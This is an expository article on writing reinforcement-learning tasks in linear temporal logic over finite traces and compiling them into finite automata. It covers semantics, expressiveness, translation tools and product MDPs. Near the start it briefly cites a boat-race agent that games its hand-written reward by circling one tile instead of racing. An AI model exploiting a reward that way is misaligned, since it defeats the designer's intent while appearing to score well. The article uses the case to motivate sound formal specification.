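# Linear temporal logic over finite traces and finite automata as task specifications for reinforcement learning

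## Tasks that depend on history, and the terms needed to state them

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions to take, using a numerical reward as feedback. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for statements about finite sequences of events, such as "the agent reaches a key before a door and never touches lava." In the late 2010s, researchers began to write tasks for reinforcement-learning agents in LTLf. A person writes the task as a formula, and software translates it into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a simple machine whose state records the agent's progress on the task. The agent then learns with the automaton's state added to its own.

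One reason to specify tasks with formulas is that hand-written rewards easily go wrong. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, give the example of a simulated boat race. The designer wants the boat to sail around the course, and the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. The agent learns to move back and forth over a single tile. A formula can describe the laps directly, and a program can then generate the reward from the formula.

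### A corridor with a key and a door

An agent moves one cell left or right at a time in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 2 and must fetch a key from cell 0 and then open a door in cell 4. The shortest solution is two moves left and then four moves right, so the agent leaves cell 2 twice, going left before it has the key and right afterwards. A fixed rule that picks the action from the cell number alone must pick the same action both times. If the rule picks left in cell 2, the agent never reaches the door, and if it picks right, the agent never reaches the key.

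Choosing moves at random helps only a little. Suppose the agent goes right with probability r in cell 2 and probability q in cell 1. The six-move solution leaves each of these cells once to the left and once to the right, so its probability is at most r(1 − r)q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1/16. With unlimited time, the agent eventually reaches the key and later the door, but only by wandering at random.

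A clock would also work here, with the agent moving left for two steps and then right. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) lets a policy depend on the time step as well as the state. But on a slippery floor, where some moves fail, the agent can't tell from the clock whether it has reached the key. It needs one bit of memory to record whether it has been in cell 0.

### Markov decision processes and rewards that depend on history

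The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the corridor, the states are the five cells and the actions are "left" and "right". An episode is one run from start to finish, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H, where H is the number of moves. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

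The discounted return of an episode is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the first move. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the sixth move contributes 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 to the return, and the same reward on the eighth move contributes only 0.48, so the agent does better to finish early. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. Q-learning, the textbook method, keeps a table of estimated Q-values for the best policy and corrects one entry after every move:

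Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The agent does not need to know P or r in advance. Alechina and Logan say that with a table and enough time, the method converges to an optimal policy.

This works because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Discounted MDPs always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) starts from this classical result. The corridor task violates the Markov assumption. The walks 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 both end with a move right from cell 3 to cell 4, but only the longer walk completes the task. No function r(s, a, s′) can give that move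 a reward of 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

A reward of this kind is history-dependent, or non-Markovian. *Do It for HER* (2026) defines it as a function of the entire sequence of states and actions so far, and notes that classical reinforcement-learning methods do not apply to it directly. In the corridor task, we can fix this by hand by adding a "has the key" flag to the state. But every new task needs its own flags, and some tasks need many. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a robot at a party that must serve exactly one drink and one snack to every guest, which requires a record for each person. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, describe an office robot that must deliver coffee and mail once each, in either order, without stepping on the decorations. An automaton supplies the flags mechanically, whatever the task.

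### From states to traces

A formula refers to atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the world at one step, such as "the agent is at the door". It cannot refer to cell numbers or camera images. The labelling function L maps each environment state to the set of atomic propositions true in it. In the corridor, L(0) = {key}, L(4) = {door}, and the other three cells have the empty label ∅. Here key means "the agent is at the key's cell", not "the agent is carrying the key", so the labels do not record what happened earlier. Bacchiani stresses that the labels are the only link between the formula and the environment. If L does not label a hazard, no formula can forbid it.

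The trace of an episode is the sequence of labels it produces. The six-move solution has seven states and therefore the trace

∅, ∅, {key}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {door}

Papers differ slightly in what they label. Bacchiani labels states, so the trace begins with the label of the initial state, and an agent that starts on lava counts as having touched lava before it acts. Alechina and Logan label transitions, so the first entry comes after the first move. The corridor example uses state labels.

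### The syntax and semantics of LTLf

The reference definition dates from 2013 and comes from De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. If a is any atomic proposition, the grammar is

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where X stands for "next" and U for "until". Take a trace l₀, l₁, …, lₙ. Whether a formula holds at position i follows from these clauses:

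- a holds at i if a is in the set lᵢ.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not hold at i.
- φ ∧ ψ holds at i if φ and ψ both hold at i.
- X φ holds at i if i < n and φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal gloss of "until" swaps its two sides, but their formal clause is the one above. "Or" and "implies" are the usual abbreviations. "Eventually", defined as F φ = true U φ, means that φ holds now or at some later position. "Always", defined as G φ = ¬F ¬φ, means that φ holds now and at every later position up to the end. Since F includes the present, a single step with the label {key, door} satisfies F(key ∧ F door). The formula F(key ∧ X F door) requires the door at a strictly later step than the key.

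The condition i < n in the clause for X makes it a strong next, so X φ is false at the last position whatever φ is, because there is no next position. X true therefore holds everywhere except at the end, and ¬X true, usually written *last*, marks the end of the trace. Formulas can also constrain the length of a trace. Campbell and Greenberg (2021) observe in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* that X X X true holds only on traces of at least four steps.

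They also give the clearest account of how negation interacts with the next operator, X. On infinite traces, ¬X φ and X ¬φ are equivalent. On a finite trace, they differ at the last position, where ¬X door is true and X ¬door is false, because X requires a next step and there is none. When φ = true, ¬X true holds at the last position and nowhere else, while X ¬true never holds.

Finite traces therefore require a second operator, the weak next, defined as ¬X ¬φ. It holds if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. The choice between the two operators matters most under "always" (G). The formula G X φ is false on every finite trace, because X φ fails at the last position. With weak next in place of X, the formula means that φ holds at every step after the first, which is probably what its writer intended.

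Notation for weak and strong next varies between papers. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses plain X for weak next and X[!] for strong next. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes them with superscripts. Campbell and Greenberg use open and filled circles, but with the opposite meanings from Roşu's earlier proof about the same logic. A formula copied from a paper into a tool can therefore change meaning. For example, on a one-step trace with an empty label, X door is false if X is strong and true if it is weak. Below, X always means strong next.

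### The running formula on three traces

The task "fetch the key, then open the door, and never touch lava" becomes

F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava

The corridor has no lava, so take a slightly different map in which the key and the door are two moves apart and some cells contain lava. A first episode produces the trace ∅, {key}, ∅, {door}. The easiest way to evaluate the formula is from the inside out, one subformula at a time:

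| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ∅ | {key} | ∅ | {door} |
| F door | true | true | true | true |
| key ∧ F door | false | true | false | false |
| F(key ∧ F door) | true | true | false | false |
| G ¬lava | true | true | true | true |

Only the column for position 0 counts in the end, and there both halves are true. The trace satisfies the formula.

In the second episode, the agent fetches the key but never reaches the door, which gives the trace ∅, {key}, ∅, ∅. Both F door and key ∧ F door are false at every position, so F(key ∧ F door) is false at position 0. The trace fails even though the agent has touched no lava. In the third episode, the agent takes a short cut through lava, which gives the trace ∅, {key}, {lava}, {door}. Here F(key ∧ F door) is true at position 0, as in the table, but ¬lava is false at position 2, so G ¬lava is false at position 0 and the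 trace fails.

One more step, with the label {door}, would turn the dawdling trace into a success, whereas no continuation of the trace with lava in it can satisfy the formula. Extending the successful trace by a step labeled {lava} would violate the formula, so the outcome also depends on when the episode stops.

### Why finite traces

LTLf is the finite-trace version of LTL, which Pnueli introduced in 1977. Computer scientists usually interpret LTL over infinite traces, because many of the programs they want to verify never terminate. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) notes that finite traces are a natural fit for reinforcement learning, where episodes end. The same formula can mean something quite different in the two settings. On an infinite trace, G F a ("always eventually a") requires a to recur forever. On a finite trace, F a must hold at the last step,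 and since no later steps remain, a itself must hold there. If it does, F a also holds at every earlier step. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that G F a and F G a ("eventually always a") are both equivalent to "a holds at the last step". A patrol of three separate rooms can be written on infinite traces as G F room1 ∧ G F room2 ∧ G F room3, but on a finite trace this formula would require the robot to be in all three rooms at once when the episode ends. Tasks that go on forever need the infinite logic, and learning is harder there. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), covers fundamental limitations in the infinite-horizon setting and practical methods in the finite-horizon setting.

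### Four recurring patterns

Most task formulas in this literature are built from a few templates. The best-known catalogue for robots is by Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, who extracted 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and distilled them into 22 patterns. They work with infinite traces, but these four patterns keep their sense on finite ones:

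| Pattern | Formula | Satisfies it | Violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in order | F(a ∧ F b) | {a}, ∅, {b} | {b}, {a} |
| Visit in any order | F a ∧ F b | {b}, {a} | {a}, ∅ |
| Avoid until | ¬a U b | ∅, {b}, {a} | {a}, {b} |
| Respond | G(a → F b) | {a}, ∅, {b} | {a}, {b}, {a} |

A formula that requires visits in a given order may still allow an early visit to the later location. Menghi and colleagues point out that F(kitchen ∧ F office), which requires a robot to visit the kitchen and then the office, also allows it to visit the office first, provided it returns there after the kitchen. They rule this out by adding an "avoid until" clause, ¬office U kitchen. The running formula also allows an early visit, since the trace {door}, {key}, {door} satisfies it. This is harmless for a locked door, because an agent that reaches it without the key only wastes time. If an early visit did damage,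 the formula would also need ¬door U key.

"Avoid until" uses U, a strong until, so b has to happen eventually. An agent that avoids a for the whole episode but never reaches b violates the formula. "Respond", by contrast, holds trivially if a never occurs.

The patterns can also be combined. Alechina and Logan write "collect wood and iron in any order and use the factory afterwards" as F(wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F(iron ∧ F factory). Different visits to the factory may satisfy the two halves, but the later visit comes after both materials have been collected, so the formula still expresses the task.

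Even with a catalogue of patterns, people may translate the same task into different formulas. Menghi and colleagues had two of their team independently match 436 plain-English requirements to patterns. The two judged 66 inexpressible with the catalogue and 102 ambiguous. Of the remaining 268, which neither had marked as ambiguous, they chose the same patterns for 112 and different ones for 156. Choosing different patterns doesn't necessarily mean that one reader was wrong, since two formulas can express the same mission. But these readers had designed the catalogue, so an ordinary user would probably do no better.

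### Deterministic finite automata

A formula defines which complete traces count as successes, but a learning agent also needs to know its progress during an episode, which the automaton tracks. In the standard definition, which *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also uses, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts: an input alphabet, here the set of all possible labels; a finite set Q of states; an initial state q₀; a transition function δ that assigns exactly one successor δ(q, l) to each state q and label l; and a set of accepting states. With the three propositions key, door and lava, there are 2³ = 8 possible labels, so every state has eight transitions, many of which usually lead to the same state.

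The DFA runs on a trace l₀, …, lₙ by starting in q₀ and moving from its current state q to δ(q, lᵢ) for each lᵢ in order. It accepts the trace if the state after lₙ is an accepting state, regardless of which states it visited earlier. For every LTLf formula there is a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, though constructing it can take a lot of computation.

A DFA for F door needs two states, "waiting" and "done". It starts in "waiting", where the four labels that contain door lead to "done" and the other four lead back to "waiting". "Done" is the accepting state, and no label leads out of it. A DFA for G ¬lava starts in an accepting state, "safe", and moves to "dead" on any label that contains lava. "Dead" is a rejecting sink, which means that it is not accepting and no label leads out of it. "Waiting" is not accepting either, but the agent can still leave it by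 reaching the door. On the trace ∅, {key}, {lava}, {door}, the automaton for G ¬lava enters its rejecting sink on the third label, one step before the agent reaches the door.

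## 1996 to 2013 and after: turning a temporal formula into an automaton

Planning researchers attached rewards to temporal formulas long before anyone used LTLf in reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove considered planners that know the transition probabilities of an MDP but face history-dependent rewards. They wrote each reward as a formula about the past, and the agent earns the reward at every step at which the formula is true of the history so far. Two past operators are enough for the key-and-door task. O φ ("once") means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step, and H φ ("historically") means that φ holds now and held at every earlier step. Evaluated at the last step of a trace, the running formula F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava is equivalent to

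O(door ∧ O key) ∧ H ¬lava

A program can evaluate this formula without storing the history. After each label, O key is true if it was true before or if the label contains key. O(door ∧ O key) is true if it was true before, or if the label contains door and O key is now true. H ¬lava stays true until a label contains lava. Three bits are enough, and once the state includes them, the reward no longer depends on the history. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove compiled the original process in a similar way into a larger MDP that an ordinary planner can solve. Each of its states combines an original state with a record of which subformulas hold.

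Sylvie Thiébaux and colleagues, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2006), wrote rewards as formulas about the future, with a special symbol marking when the agent earns the reward. Their larger MDP pairs each state with the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. The planner rewrites this formula after every step and creates new pairs only as its search reaches them. Favorito (2022), in *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics*, lists both papers among the uses of temporal logic in AI. In both, the component added to the state plays the same role as a DFA state.

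### What LTLf can and cannot express

A regular language is a set of traces that some DFA accepts. Every LTLf formula defines a regular language, but some regular languages have no LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi combined older theorems to show that LTLf defines exactly the star-free languages. A regular expression can describe these using union, concatenation and complement, without the star that means "any number of repetitions". First-order logic with variables for positions in the trace defines the same languages. Star-free expressions can still describe some repetition. For example, "no lava at any step" is the complement of "lava at some step".

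LTLf cannot express some simple tasks, such as "the switch was toggled an even number of times", where the proposition toggle is true at each step where the agent flips the switch. A DFA can express this one with only two states, "even" and "odd", and moves between them at each toggle.

To see why LTLf cannot count toggles in this way, take traces in which every label is {toggle}, so that the number of toggles is the length of the trace. The value of a formula at some position then depends only on how many steps remain. For every LTLf formula, this value stops changing once enough steps remain:

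- An atomic proposition has the same value at every position.
- If the values of φ and ψ have settled, so have those of ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ, and X φ settles one step later than φ.
- Suppose φ and ψ have settled, and consider φ U ψ. If ψ is true, φ U ψ is true. If both are false, φ U ψ is false. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same value as it has with one step fewer remaining, so it doesn't change either.

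LTLf cannot express "the number of toggles is even", because that statement keeps alternating between true and false as the trace gets longer, and no LTLf formula can alternate like that.

Whether LTLf can express that the number of toggles is even depends on the labels. If the labelling function reports the switch's position, on or off, instead of the act of toggling, the number is even exactly when the switch ends where it began. LTLf can express this as on ↔ F(on ∧ ¬X true), since ¬X true marks the last step. A designer who finds that LTLf cannot express a task may therefore be able to fix the problem by adding a proposition.

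The alternative is a stronger logic. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the regular expression ρ and that φ holds where the stretch ends. The toggle task becomes

⟨((¬toggle)∗ ; toggle ; (¬toggle)∗ ; toggle)∗ ; (¬toggle)∗⟩ end

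where the semicolon means "followed by", the star means "any number of times", and *end* holds when no labels remain. LDLf expresses every regular language, and De Giacomo and Vardi give a linear-time translation into it from both LTLf and regular expressions. The extra power does not raise the worst-case cost of basic reasoning. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete for both logics, which means that an algorithm needs an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the formula and that the problem is as hard as any with this property.

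### Three automata and their sizes

De Giacomo and Vardi's translation starts with an alternating automaton, whose states are essentially the subformulas of the task. Its transitions can contain "or", which requires success from at least one of two states, and "and", which splits the run into two branches that must both succeed. The running formula begins with an "and", so one branch checks for the key and then the door while the other checks for lava. When the first branch reads {key}, it reaches an "or", where it can either move on to checking for the door or keep checking for a later key.

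A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) can choose between transitions, but unlike the alternating automaton, it can't require several branches to all accept. To imitate the alternating automaton, it has to record in each state the set of subformulas that are active at the same time. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can't choose between transitions, so it has to follow all possible runs of the NFA at once, and each of its states is a set of NFA states.

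| Automaton | What one state records | Number of states for n subformulas |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | a subformula | proportional to n |
| Nondeterministic | a set of subformulas that must all succeed | up to about 2ⁿ |
| Deterministic | a set of such sets, at least one of which must succeed | up to about 2^(2ⁿ) |

The DFA's worst-case size is doubly exponential in n. For n = 10, the NFA has at most 1,024 states, and the bound for the DFA is a number with 309 digits.

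Converting an NFA to a DFA can increase the number of states exponentially, as in the task "a held n steps before the end". For n = 2, the formula is F(a ∧ X X ¬X true), and each further step adds one X. An NFA needs only n + 2 states, because it can wait, guess that the current a is the right one, and then count n more labels. A DFA cannot guess, and the episode could end at any time, so it has to track which of the last n + 1 labels contained a. This takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ states.

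No DFA for this formula can have fewer states. If two histories of n + 1 labels differ somewhere in whether a held, adding the right number of labels to both puts that difference exactly n steps before the end, so one trace satisfies the formula and the other violates it. The DFA must therefore be in different states after the two histories. For n = 19, it needs more than a million states.

A different memory task produces both exponentials. Suppose a robot sees a series of n-bit codes, then a signal, then one last code, and succeeds if the last code is one it has already seen. An LTLf formula can require that some earlier code agrees with the last one in bit 1, in bit 2 and so on, and its length grows only with the square of n. But the DFA needs a different state for each set of codes that may have appeared. There are 2ⁿ possible codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, so five-bit codes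 require about 4.3 billion states.

Most formulas do not behave like this. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which the smallest DFA for a realistic specification was rarely more than exponential in the length of the formula. The smallest DFAs were even orders of magnitude smaller than the NFAs that the standard algorithms produced, although the worst-case bounds suggest the opposite.

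Even a single exponential increase in size can be a lot for a learning agent, and it occurs in ordinary tasks. For the robot that must serve exactly one drink and one snack to every guest, the DFA has to record whether each guest has received each item, which gives four combinations per guest. With ten guests, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, plus a rejecting sink for serving anyone a second drink or snack. Any two of these states differ in what the robot still has to do, so no translator can merge them.

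### Building the running formula's DFA by progression

For small formulas, the easiest way to get a DFA by hand is progression, which rewrites a formula after each label into the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The rules follow from the meanings of the operators:

- An atomic proposition becomes true if the label contains it and false otherwise.
- For ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ, progress the parts and keep the connective.
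- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ, where φ′ is the result of progressing φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ φ U ψ).

Each distinct formula that results is a state of the automaton. The initial state is the task itself, F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava. If the label is ∅, key becomes false, so key ∧ F door becomes false and F(key ∧ F door) becomes false ∨ F(key ∧ F door), which simplifies to F(key ∧ F door). G ¬lava also stays the same. The same happens with the label {door}, because the agent does not have the key yet.

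With the label {key}, key becomes true and F door stays F door. The left half of the task therefore becomes

F door ∨ F(key ∧ F door)

In other words, the agent can go to the door now, or it can fetch the key again and then go to the door. The second option is redundant because any trace that satisfies F(key ∧ F door) also satisfies F door, so the whole disjunction is equivalent to F door. But the rules don't reveal this, since they treat F door and F(key ∧ F door) as unrelated formulas.

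From this state, ∅ and {key} change nothing of substance, and a label with door but no lava leaves only G ¬lava. A label with lava turns any of these formulas into false, which stays false forever. That makes four states:

| State | Formula for the rest of the trace | ∅ | {key} | {door} | {key, door} | Any label with lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key | F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava | no key | key held | no key | done | lava |
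| key held | (F door ∨ F(key ∧ F door)) ∧ G ¬lava | key held | key held | done | done | lava |
| done | G ¬lava | done | done | done | done | lava |
| lava | false | lava | lava | lava | lava | lava |

Minimisation merges states that accept the same traces from there on. It therefore treats F door ∨ F(key ∧ F door) and F door as one state, which is why the "key held" state is usually labelled with the simpler formula F door ∧ G ¬lava. Only the longer version occurs in this automaton, so minimisation merges no states and the automaton still has four.

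Without some simplification, the automaton would not be finite, because every further {key} adds another copy of F door to the disjunction and each longer formula would count as a new state. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual remedy, propositional equivalence. The translator treats each temporal subformula as a Boolean variable and merges formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic. This removes the duplicate copies, since p ∨ p is equivalent to p, but it does not reduce F door ∨ F(key ∧ F door) to F door, because p ∨ q is not equivalent to p. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of states is then at most 2^(2ⁿ) for n subformulas, which matches the earlier bound.

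A program can also progress the formula during an episode without building the whole automaton. Some later methods include the progressed formula in a neural network's input.

### Deciding acceptance when the trace ends

Progression produces a formula about the rest of the trace, but at the end of an episode nothing remains of the trace. For the running formula, an unfinished F or U then counts as false, because the event it requires did not happen. A remaining G counts as true, because no steps are left that could violate it. "No key" and "key held" both contain an unfinished F, so they are not accepting. "Done" contains only G ¬lava, so it is accepting, and "lava" is the rejecting sink.

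Of the three episodes from the previous section, the successful one ends in "done", the dawdling one ends in "key held", and the one that crosses lava ends in the sink. "Done" is not a sink, because a later step on lava leads out of it.

Strong and weak next (X) differ at the last step, but X door progresses to door under both, so the progressed formula alone does not determine whether the trace may stop. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues solve this by adding a bit to each transition. The transition leads to the progressed formula, and the bit records whether the current label may be the last one. The bit is 0 for strong X and an unfinished F, and 1 for weak X and a remaining G. Boolean connectives in the formula apply to the bits too. A conventional DFA marks states as accepting instead, so it may need two copies of a state in such cases.

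All this assumes that the trace has at least one label. According to the documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, allowing the empty trace would require two kinds of negation. One would mean "there is a first step and p is false there", and the other would also be true if there is no first step. When labels belong to states, the initial state supplies one label, so the trace is never empty.

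### Translation tools

The automaton can have a very large number of states, though it usually doesn't. The number of labels always doubles with each atomic proposition, so with 20 propositions, software that stored the automaton as a plain table would need more than a million columns, one for each label.

Multi-terminal binary decision diagrams store the transitions compactly. Each diagram tests one proposition at a time and ends in the next state. In the running example, the diagram for "no key" first tests whether the label contains lava. If it does, the next state is "lava". Otherwise the diagram tests for key, and without a key the state stays "no key". With a key, it tests for door, and the next state is "done" if door is present and "key held" if not. The diagram for "key held" ends with the same door test, so the two diagrams can share that part. The whole automaton needs five tests,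 whereas the full table has 4 × 8 = 32 entries.

The tool MONA, which dates from 1995, already used this representation. It translates logical formulas with variables for positions into minimal DFAs, so a user first has to rewrite the LTLf formula in first-order logic. De Giacomo and Vardi give the rules, and the running formula becomes

∃x ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ key(x) ∧ door(y)) ∧ ¬∃z lava(z)

MONA builds a DFA for each part of this formula, starting with the smallest, and minimises after every step. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) adopted MONA after comparing the performance of DFA constructions, and *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) used the same route to compute strategies for MDPs with known transition probabilities. Spot long relied on another route. It translated the LTLf formula into an LTL formula on infinite traces, with an extra proposition for "the trace has not ended yet",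 then built an automaton for infinite traces and converted it into a DFA.

Minimising early helps because combining automata creates redundant states. A DFA for F(key ∧ F door) has three states and one for G ¬lava has two, so a DFA for the conjunction that tracks both has six. In three of these the agent has touched lava, and it no longer matters whether it had the key. Minimisation merges those three into one, leaving four states. If a tool minimised only after combining 50 such automata, the intermediate automaton could be far too large.

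But minimising a large automaton takes a lot of computation, so Bansal and colleagues' tool, Lisa, minimises only while the automata are small. It is designed for tasks that are conjunctions of many small formulas, as most large specifications are. MONA or Spot builds a minimal DFA for each formula, and Lisa then repeatedly combines the two smallest automata and minimises the result. Once the automata grow past a threshold (in most experiments, 800 states for the smaller of the next two or 2,500 for their combination), Lisa encodes the states as bits and stops minimising. This is practical because a million states fit in 20 bits, and minimisation would have saved only one or two of those bits, since it typically removed just a half to two thirds of the states.

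Bansal and colleagues tested this on 454 formulas, with a limit of one hour and 8 GB of memory for each. The MONA route built DFAs for 307 formulas, a version of Lisa that always minimises built them for 338, and Lisa itself for 372. Most of the difference came from large automata. Among the formulas whose smallest DFA has at least 100,000 states, MONA built 8 DFAs and Lisa built 26. The tests were not very representative, because 400 of the 454 formulas were random conjunctions.

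De Giacomo and Favorito (2021), in *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata*, break the formula down completely. Their tool, Lydia, builds and minimises a DFA for every operator, and it also accepts LDLf. In theory, its running time can be worse than doubly exponential, because each nested star can add another exponential, but the final DFA is minimal, so its size stays within the usual doubly exponential bound. On 24 formulas describing the game of Nim, with five minutes for each, Lydia finished 19, Lisa 16 and the MONA route one. For a mid-sized instance, Lydia took 35 seconds and Lisa 109. On the largest formulas describing binary counters, Lisa succeeded but Lydia ran out of memory. Which tool is faster depends on whether the formula splits into small conjuncts.

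The newest translator, in Spot since 2025, uses progression again. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues compute the decision diagram for a formula directly from the diagrams of its parts, which progresses the formula for all labels at once, without translating it into first-order logic. They tested their tool on a harder problem than translation, deciding whether a controller can satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. Even with its preprocessing switched off, it solved more cases within 15 minutes than any of seven other tools, including Lisa and Lydia. Part of that advantage may come from being able to solve the resulting game before the DFA is complete. But a version that built the whole DFA first came close to the best results, which suggests that the translation is fast too.

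*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives a more direct figure for Spot's translator. DFA construction exceeded the 300-second limit on only 30 of 1,145 benchmark instances, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas. However, the tool translated the conjuncts separately, so this result is weak evidence of how often a single DFA for the whole conjunction would be feasible.

Also in 2026, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues extended the method to a class of infinite-trace formulas called obligations. These combine requirements that something happen with requirements that something never happen. The running formula is an obligation when read on infinite traces. Obligations make up 40 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue of specifications, so the method is useful for many tasks without a fixed end.

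### Formulas about the past

The doubly exponential worst case also depends on the language we write the task in. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) returned to formulas that refer only to the past, like those of Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. These formulas have the same expressive power as LTLf when evaluated at the end of a finite trace, but the size of the DFA is at most exponential in the length of the formula.

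The three bits at the beginning of this section show why. To update a past formula after a new label, a program needs only the label and the previous values of the subformulas. It can store one bit per subformula, so m subformulas give at most about 2ᵐ states. The update involves no guessing, so the automaton is deterministic from the start. In the running task, only six of the eight combinations of the three bits can occur, because O(door ∧ O key) cannot be true while O key is false. Merging the three combinations in which H ¬lava is false gives the same four states as before.

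Writing a task as a past formula doesn't shrink its smallest DFA, which depends only on which traces count as successes. "a held n steps before the end" still needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, and the robot with ten guests still needs over a million. The only difference is that a short past formula can't have a doubly exponential DFA. The task with the codes therefore needs a long past formula. Its DFA needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, so any past formula for it must have at least about 2ⁿ subformulas. With 20-bit codes, that is more than a million, whereas the LTLf formula has roughly a thousand symbols.

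Automatic conversion from LTLf can therefore lose everything that the past form gains. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues likewise conclude that users benefit only if they write the task in terms of the past from the start. This is natural for "the door is open and the agent had the key before", but less so for the "respond" pattern G(a → F b), which requires a b at or after every a. In the past form, this pattern becomes ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b)), where S stands for "since". A reader has to work out that this formula rules out an a with no b at that step or since.

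## 2018: adding the automaton's state to the agent's state

Once a task has a DFA, the agent can use the automaton's state as its memory. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) worked out this construction for both logics in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*. Like Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), they enlarge the MDP, but they add the states of standard DFAs instead of a record of subformulas, so existing tools can build and minimise the added part.

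### The product MDP

The designer supplies pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ) of a formula and a number. After every move, the agent receives the reward rᵢ for each formula φᵢ that the trace so far satisfies. For example, one pair could give a reward of 10 for the key-and-door task, and another could give a reward of −5 for every step on lava, using the formula F(lava ∧ ¬X true), which holds when the latest label contains lava.

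Each formula φᵢ has a DFA with transition function δᵢ. The product MDP combines these automata with the environment:

- A state is a tuple (s, q₁, …, qₘ) of an environment state and one state from each automaton.
- The actions are those of the environment.
- An action a leads from (s, q₁, …, qₘ) to (s′, q′₁, …, q′ₘ) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if q′ᵢ = δᵢ(qᵢ, L(s′)) for every i, and with probability 0 otherwise.
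- The reward for this transition is the sum of the rᵢ for which q′ᵢ is an accepting state.

The environment may still move at random, but the next automaton states follow from the label of s′. With state labels, the automata also read L(s₀) before the first move. This version comes from the 2019 paper by De Giacomo and colleagues on "restraining bolts", which are rewards that an outside authority adds to an agent's own. In the 2018 original, the automata read the state that the agent is leaving, so each reward arrives one move later.

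Brafman and colleagues prove that the product is equivalent to the original process with its history-dependent reward. Each history of the original process corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability and rewards, because the history determines the automaton states. In the product, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

The agent can therefore use a policy for the product in the original process by running the automata on its history so far and looking up the action for the resulting tuple. A policy that is optimal in the product is also optimal in the original process, even compared with policies that can use the whole history, so the agent needs no memory beyond the automaton states. This holds because any history-dependent policy could also run in the product, which is an ordinary MDP, and a discounted MDP always has an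 optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

Adding a new reward adds one more automaton and leaves the others unchanged. But the number of tuples is the product of the automata's sizes, so ten automata with three states each multiply the number of environment states by up to 59,049.

### The corridor again

The corridor has the key in cell 0, the door in cell 4 and no lava, so F(key ∧ F door) is enough to specify the task. The formula's DFA has three states, "no key", "key held" and "done", which makes 15 pairs of cell and automaton state. If the episode ends at "done", only nine of them can occur, because the agent always gets the key in cell 0 and always finishes when it reaches cell 4 with the key.

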